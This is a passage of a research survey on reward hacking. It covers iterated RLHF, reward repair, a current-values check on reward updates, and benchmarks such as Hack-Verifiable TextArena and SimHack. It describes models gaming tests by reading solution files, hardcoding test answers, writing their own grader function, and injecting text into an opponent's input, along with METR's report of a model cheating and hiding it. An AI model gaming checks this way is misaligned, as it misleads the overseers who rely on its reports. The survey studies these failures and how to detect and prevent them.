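Retraining the reward model can also lower the reward for an answer that previously scored well, so the policy has to unlearn that answer. Cooper, a method mentioned in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, trains the policy and the reward model together. This gives the policy less time to exploit an outdated reward model, but it makes the reward change throughout training.

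### Four rounds of retraining

To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of every answer, which is too expensive to get from people. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Gao and co-workers instead used a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labels the preferences that train a smaller reward model and also measures the true quality of the policy's answers.

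Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used this setup to study repeated retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, the main reward model 70 million and the gold model 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model, and trained a policy on it.

After the first round, policies far from the starting model (a KL divergence above about 200) got negative gold scores. In the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive even at that distance when the researchers restarted each policy from the original model. The gap between the two reward models' scores also narrowed from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every method they tried.

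Training the reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of constant size. This fits the selection argument, since more data reduces the reward model's errors.

Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable choice. A policy carried over from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. By then its entropy had fallen, so it produced less varied answers and had fewer alternatives to learn from. Starting from a mixture of old and new policies gave steady improvement on average but couldn't fix the worst runs. A better reward model therefore doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one.

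These were small models. Because the gold model never changed, the results separate the effect of correcting the reward model from the effect of changing people's tastes. A system trained on real users could face both at once.

### Repairing a handwritten reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from a reward function written by a person and learn a correction to it, instead of learning the whole reward from preferences. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, uses

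repaired reward = proxy reward + g

where g is a neural network whose output starts at zero. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current repaired reward and asks for preferences between that policy's attempts and those of a reference policy, which can be an older or simple one. It then updates g to fit all the preferences so far.

The update initially assumes that the proxy's main error is rewarding bad behavior too highly. Suppose the proxy in the traffic example gives 10 to an attempt that blocks the on-ramp and 6 to one that lets cars merge, but the evaluator prefers merging. Raising the second score or lowering the first could fit this preference, and the update favors lowering the first. If the proxy already ranks two attempts correctly, the update favors leaving both scores unchanged. Both constraints weaken over time in case the assumption is wrong.

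The researchers tested the method on traffic control, pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses for diabetes and a small grid of tomato plants. It matched or beat every alternative within the number of preferences allowed, and outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks. Several alternatives alternately improved and worsened as more preferences arrived, because small changes to the reward caused large changes in the policy. Without access to the true reward, a developer wouldn't know when to stop them. The researchers ran each method three times and used simulated preferences. On the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, so the repair hadn't removed every error.

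If the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, the method guarantees that it does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. The proof assumes that evaluators compare every pair of attempts, that they do so without error by regret (how far the choices in each attempt fall short of the best possible ones), and that the repaired reward agrees with all their answers. If the trained policy were worse than the reference policy, evaluators would prefer some reference attempt to one of the trained policy's attempts, and the repaired reward would have to agree. This is impossible because the trained policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so none of its attempts has any regret under that reward and no other attempt can rank higher.

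The guarantee is only as strong as the reference policy, which waters just some of the plants on the tomato grid. The experiments also violated the guarantee's assumptions, since the simulated preferences were noisy and compared returns instead of regret. The paper separately bounds how much reward the agent misses while learning, but only for a version with extra exploration, which the researchers didn't test.

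### Judging a change by present values

Retraining and repair correct a reward after the agent has exploited it. An older proposal, called current utility optimization, is that an agent should use its present values to judge any change to those values before accepting it. Opryshko and colleagues turned this into a working algorithm for agents that learn from a replay buffer. The agent has a reward model and value estimates, which it first trains on data without any hacking. When a new transition brings a reward that differs from the prediction, the algorithm does the following:

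1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without it.
2. It runs both resulting policies and scores them with the original agent's reward model and value estimates, which it keeps fixed.
3. If the copy that learned from the transition scores at least as well, the transition goes into the buffer. Otherwise, the algorithm discards it and restarts the episode.

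Suppose the agent in the column of cells has learned that the bottom cell is worth 1, and then encounters the software fault that gives a reward of 2 for entering the top cell. A copy of the agent that learns from this transition goes up from cell 1, while a copy that doesn't still goes down. By the agent's current values, going up is worth 0 and going down is worth 0.81, so the algorithm discards the transition. If the goal had unexpectedly given a reward of 3 instead, both copies would still go down and score the same, so the algorithm would accept the transition.

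The copies must be trained for long enough. When the researchers compared the policy before and after a single update, the check didn't reliably prevent hacking, because one update barely changes what the agent does. By the time its behavior changes, its values have already changed.

If the scores are never off by more than ε, accepting a transition can lower the true return of the resulting policy by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. The factor is 2 because one copy's score may be too high and the other's too low. The algorithm also never rejects a transition that would improve the true return by more than 2ε. These limits apply to each decision, so small losses could add up over many decisions.

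The researchers tested the algorithm on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. They also tested a simpler method, which freezes the reward model after the initial training, ignores the observed rewards and has no check:

| Task | How the agent can exploit the reward | Did the frozen model match training on the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays +5, but using it moves the box the wrong way | Yes |
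| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present | No |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato | No |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the reward for rocks from −1 to +10 | Yes |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding the arm in one small region pays +50 | Yes |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Hard footfalls at speed trigger a false sensor bonus | Yes |
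| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Running with its front close to the ground triggers a false sensor bonus | Yes |

Ordinary learners exploited the reward in these seven tasks, while agents with the new check did about as well in all of them as agents trained on the true reward. But the frozen reward model did the same in five, so most of the protection in those five may come from the clean initial data. The comparison on Tomato Watering isn't fair, because the check used a model of the environment that the bucket couldn't distort. Only Absent Supervisor gives clear evidence that the check itself helps.

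The method also needs conditions that may be hard to meet. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected the initial data in versions without the exploit. In Box Moving, an agent without this initial training hacked the reward like an ordinary agent. The algorithm scored policies using the environment's true dynamics in every test except one in Box Moving. Training on the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. In Absent Supervisor, detection became less consistent when the researchers displayed ten supervisors instead of one, although this changed only what the agent saw.

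An agent can't reject an exploit that it already values. If the boat in *CoastRunners* had learned from the start that bonus tokens are good, the check would let it go around in circles. Present values can also block good changes, as Bob's initial taste does. In the ten-step example, an agent judging by its present values would reject the change of taste by −8 to 10, and the music lessons by the same margin. Opryshko and colleagues warn that an agent whose initial values are wrong may entrench them.

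## Whether these difficulties cause reward hacking

Reward hacking can accompany each of these difficulties. A boat circles for bonus tokens instead of finishing its race, an agent hides errors from an evaluator who reads only a log, and a recommender changes the tastes of the people who rate it. But researchers often build their experiments to produce hacking, so finding it alongside a difficulty doesn't prove that the difficulty caused it. The argument that it does has four premises:

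1. The difficulty leads designers to add a proxy reward or to rely more heavily on one.
2. The proxy departs from the intended reward somewhere the agent can reach.
3. The agent finds the exploit more easily than the intended solution.
4. The same difficulty keeps the designers from noticing.

An agent can start hacking even if its designers notice at once, so the last premise only helps explain why hacking would continue.

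### Proxies with and without the difficulties

Sparse rewards push designers towards proxies. Verma's software agent almost never passed the tests, so Verma added rewards for running commands and changing code. These rewards favored activity over repairs. However, designers can keep the sparse reward and use easier tasks, relabeled failures or short segments from a stronger model. Designers also add proxies when they don't need them, as almost all of Booth and colleagues' participants did in the grid world with food and water.

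Designers have less choice about using a proxy reward when nobody can see everything the agent did, because they can only score the part that people can see. The same is true when people's judgments change over time. A developer who waited a year for a user's considered opinion would have nothing to train on in the meantime, so developers use clicks and ratings.

The proxy almost certainly ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the intended reward, since Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy does. Potential-based shaping adds no such error, but the task's own reward may already contain one.

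Whether the agent can reach the error depends on the environment as well as the reward. The participants' reward functions led to a good policy much less often when the food and water were in opposite corners of the grid than when they were in adjacent ones. The reward functions were the same in both layouts, so the layout caused the difference. The researchers calculated the best policies under each reward for this comparison, and a training agent might never have found them.

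### Harder tasks and more hacking

An agent that can easily solve a task has little to gain from an exploit. If agents hack because the exploit is easier than the task, they should hack more often when the task gets harder and the exploit stays the same.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested this on language models with Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a set of 21 text games in which they planted exploits. Each game comes with a simulated file system that the model can browse. The researchers know where every exploit is, so a program can record each use without a person or another model having to judge it. The table shows how often 12 models used each kind:

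| Exploit | Example | Games | Average hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file with the solution | The target word in *Wordle* | 13 | 12.7% |
| Using a bug in the game's code | *Tower of Hanoi* lets a larger disk go on a smaller one | 5 | 34.8% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | A file with both players' prompts | 8 | 17.5% |
| Inserting text into the opponent's input | A file that the opponent receives every turn | 8 | 3.8% |

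Each model played five sessions of three games in every environment, and a session counted as hacked if the model used an exploit at least once. The average rate over the four kinds of exploit was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. These models were current in the spring of 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. A model's rate for one kind of exploit is a poor predictor of its rate for another. For example, GPT-5.4 mini never read a solution file but used a bug in 40% of sessions. That figure comes from about 25 sessions, so its standard error is about 10 percentage points.

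In a separate experiment with five models, the researchers made three of the games harder in five steps. They allowed fewer guesses in *Wordle*, added disks to *Tower of Hanoi*, and shuffled the tiles of the *15-puzzle* more thoroughly. The solution file and the bug were available at every level. For most models and games, the hack rate rose with each step.

This is good evidence that difficulty itself makes hacking more likely, because the exploits stayed the same. Each combination of model, game and level had only ten sessions, so a hack rate of 30% has a standard error of about 14 points, but the pattern recurred across most combinations. Harder versions of *Tower of Hanoi* and the *15-puzzle* also take more moves, which may give a model more chances to find the exploit. *Wordle* doesn't have this problem, because its harder versions allow fewer guesses and are therefore shorter. However,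 the models had finished training, so the experiment measures how difficulty affects a trained model's behavior, not how sparse rewards during training affect it.

The rates also depend on what counts as a hack. The *Wordle* prompt gives the rules but doesn't forbid looking at other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open one out of curiosity or use a bug by accident. Accidents can't explain all of the hacking, because some models restated a rule in their reasoning before breaking it, and in sessions of ten *Wordle* games, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. When the instructions explicitly forbade hacking, all five models hacked less, but the rates stayed above zero.

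The games also show that an agent can hack when nothing is hidden from it. Three of the five games with planted bugs, Sudoku, the *15-puzzle* and *Tower of Hanoi*, display the whole board. One model, gpt-oss-120B, used bugs in 44% of its sessions, more than the two games with hidden information could account for alone. Hidden information can still create an exploit. In *Wordle*, the model is supposed to work out the hidden word from its guesses, but reading it from a file is easier. Comparing the two groups of games wouldn't isolate the effect of hidden information, because they differ in many other ways.

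### When hacking takes over during training

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied how hacking spreads while a model is still learning. They carried out 325 training runs on programming problems, using GRPO and two Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The reward was

r = 0.5 × [the program compiles] + 3 × [it passes the real tests or the loophole check]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A model could therefore earn the full 3.5 without solving the problem. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a function that would test the program but didn't show it. If the model wrote its own version of that function, the loophole check ran the model's version. In the other 20 runs, the prompt showed a few example tests, and the model could pass by storing their answers. One program that was supposed to count the ways of coloring a grid contained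 the answers for three grid sizes and returned zero for all others.

Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. They found that a model that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach this point sooner. The onset shifted when they changed the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per problem or the learning rate, and it also varied between runs with identical settings.

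The simulator SimHack predicts when reward hacking will begin without running the training. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities and then adjusts the probabilities in a way learned from real runs. A rewarded hack on one problem can raise the probability of hacking on others.

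After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, the researchers used it to predict when reward hacking would begin in eight training setups for the larger one. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the same setup. Its ranking of the setups from earliest to latest onset had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ranking. The simulator worked with the same pool of problems throughout, so these results don't establish that it could predict hacking on new problems or through new loopholes.

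In real training, reward hacking began earlier when easy problems came first than with many other orders. More rollouts per problem could also make it start earlier. Both are common remedies for sparse rewards, and neither changes the reward. Such remedies can therefore make an agent start hacking sooner even if the designers have added no new proxy.

Deng and colleagues suggest that starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones until late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks. GRPO's formula shows how this could happen. Suppose that all 16 programs in a group compile and one of them hacks. If the other 15 fail, the hack gets an advantage of +3.87. If eight of the 15 are correct, the hack and the correct programs each get +0.88. So when one program hacks a problem that the model never solves, training reinforces only the hack.

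The researchers used the same starting model and loophole when they compared different orders of problems, so the experiment isolates the effect of order. It doesn't isolate the effect of rare correct answers, because changing the order also changes which problems the model sees while hacking is spreading. Researchers could test the effect of rare correct answers directly by training the same model on easy and hard problems that have the same loophole and the same initial rate of hacking.

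Designers can also use the order to delay hacking. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four hand-designed orders. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. The models also solved 4.7% more problems without hacking before hacking began.

### When the agent can't find the exploit

Sparse rewards and hidden states can also protect against reward hacking, because training can't reinforce an exploit until the agent has found it. In the combination lock, an exploit that required 20 exact moves would be as hard to find by chance as the reward.

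The effect of more rollouts fits this. An exploit that appears in one in 1,000 rollouts will turn up in 1.6% of groups of 16 and 6.2% of groups of 64. Roth and colleagues likewise found that models hacked less when the exploits were harder to use. In the easiest version of their file system, the prompt includes the solution's location. In the hardest, the solution file is encrypted and the key is in a separate folder.

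A sparse reward favors hacking only if the exploit is easier to find than the intended solution. If both are equally hard to find, the agent may find neither. Exploration methods such as novelty bonuses then help it find both, and whether it hacks the reward depends on which it finds first.

### An experiment on reward density

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested directly whether sparse rewards lead to more hacking. They made the reward dense or sparse, simple or complex, and closely or loosely aligned with the true objective. They trained agents with all eight combinations in five environments, 15 times each, for a total of 600 runs:

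| Change to the reward | Change in hacking frequency | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Dense instead of sparse | −18.7% | < 0.001 |
| High instead of low alignment | −31.2% | < 0.001 |
| Complex instead of simple | +9.4% | 0.003 |
| Extra effect if dense and highly aligned | −7.6% | 0.021 |
| Extra effect if dense and complex | +5.2% | 0.089 |
| Extra effect if highly aligned and complex | −8.9% | 0.012 |

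In principle, this design isolates density as a cause, because the researchers varied it separately from the other two properties. The result seems to contradict the objection that a plain outcome reward is safer because it has fewer parts to exploit. But adding shaping rewards usually makes the reward more complex as well as denser. The estimates add up to −18.7 + 9.4 + 5.2 = −4.1%, so most of the benefit disappears. Without the last term, which isn't statistically significant, the total is −9.3%. If the shaping also makes the reward less aligned with the true objective, as the bonus for every step down did in the column, hacking could increase overall.

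Agents can also hack a plain outcome reward, even if it has only one gap. Li and colleagues trained agents on final results alone, and the agents learned to use a forbidden tool almost every time. The models in *SimHack* learned to exploit a reward with only two terms.

The main weakness of the 600-run experiment is that it may have used a circular method to identify hacking. The paper doesn't say outright how Shihab and colleagues labeled those runs. In another part of the study, experts labeled 2,156 episodes by hand, and six automated detectors labeled the other 13,091. An episode counted as hacked if at least three detectors flagged it. The researchers acknowledge that this is circular, because the detectors both define and measure hacking.

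If the detectors did the labeling, sparse rewards may have caused more false alarms. One detector flags any score more than three interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. If an agent succeeds without hacking in 10% of episodes and scores zero in the rest, both quartiles are zero and the detector flags every success. Another detector takes into account how often the reward suddenly changes by more than three standard deviations. In a 200-step episode with a single reward of 1, that reward is 14 standard deviations above the mean. If three of the six detectors must flag an episode for it to count as hacking, a legitimate success that triggers both of these would need only one more false alarm to be mislabeled.

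The estimate for alignment has a related problem. Two of the detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, so changing how closely the two agree can affect the label even if the agent behaves the same way. The 18.7% figure therefore suggests that denser rewards reduce hacking, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much. Shihab and colleagues revised the paper in January 2026 under a new title, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, so the figure is best attributed only to the July 2025 version.

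Hacking is also common with dense rewards. Simulated robots normally receive a reward at every step, and experts found hacking in 16.2% of the robot episodes they labeled by hand. Process reward models provide dense rewards for reasoning, and Tiwari and colleagues' model learned to exploit them too. *EST-PRM* (2026) proposes testing for this weakness by checking whether someone can systematically manipulate the scores without changing whether the solution is correct. Hacking therefore doesn't require sparse rewards, although they could still make it more frequent.

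### When designers notice the hacking

Some of these difficulties hide reward hacking from designers. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator doesn't see the agent's failures and so overrates its work. Shihab and colleagues' detectors need a well-defined true objective, so they are of little use where people disagree about the goal. A changing reward can also make a detector's baseline for normal behavior outdated.

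For language models that write code, however, Deng and colleagues describe hacking as "often detectable but difficult to prevent". More complex environments have more loopholes than developers can find and close in advance. If developers penalize the hacks they detect, the model may learn to disguise them, as happened under some of Li and colleagues' fixed monitors.

Detecting a hack also doesn't reveal how the agent would have done without it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated:

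| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model had the highest rate of cheating of any publicly tested model. It exploited faults in the test setup, obtained answers it wasn't meant to see, and tried to hide this.

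Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success treats the exploit as the intended work. When METR excluded these attempts, it had no data left on several of its most informative long tasks, so the model must have cheated in every attempt at them. This fits the finding that models hack more on harder tasks, but it only shows a correlation between long tasks and cheating. Long tasks may also offer more opportunities to cheat, and METR didn't vary task length while keeping everything else the same.

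Agents may also look for information about a scoring system they can't see. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in another evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how its scorer worked.

### Isolating hidden states and changing rewards

Few experiments isolate an evaluator's limited view as the cause of hacking. Lang and colleagues come closest, because they directly varied what the evaluator believed about a silent log, but their evaluator was simulated. Li and colleagues trained real language models, but their fixed and trained monitors both read the whole record, so comparing them shows the value of training monitors, not of letting them see more. A direct test would show some evaluators the whole record and others only part of it, and keep everything else the same.

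The evidence that changing rewards cause reward hacking is mixed. An agent can have an incentive to influence the people who rate it, as in the recommender example. But only one of Williams and colleagues' four settings let the model's behavior affect later ratings, and the model also learned harmful behavior in other settings. Retraining a reward model also changes the reward, but in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, retraining reduced overoptimization.

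Researchers could isolate the effect of influence by training one copy of a model with simulated users whose tastes it can change, and another with users who start with the same tastes and keep them. If both copies learned to manipulate their users equally often, the chance to change the reward couldn't explain the manipulation.
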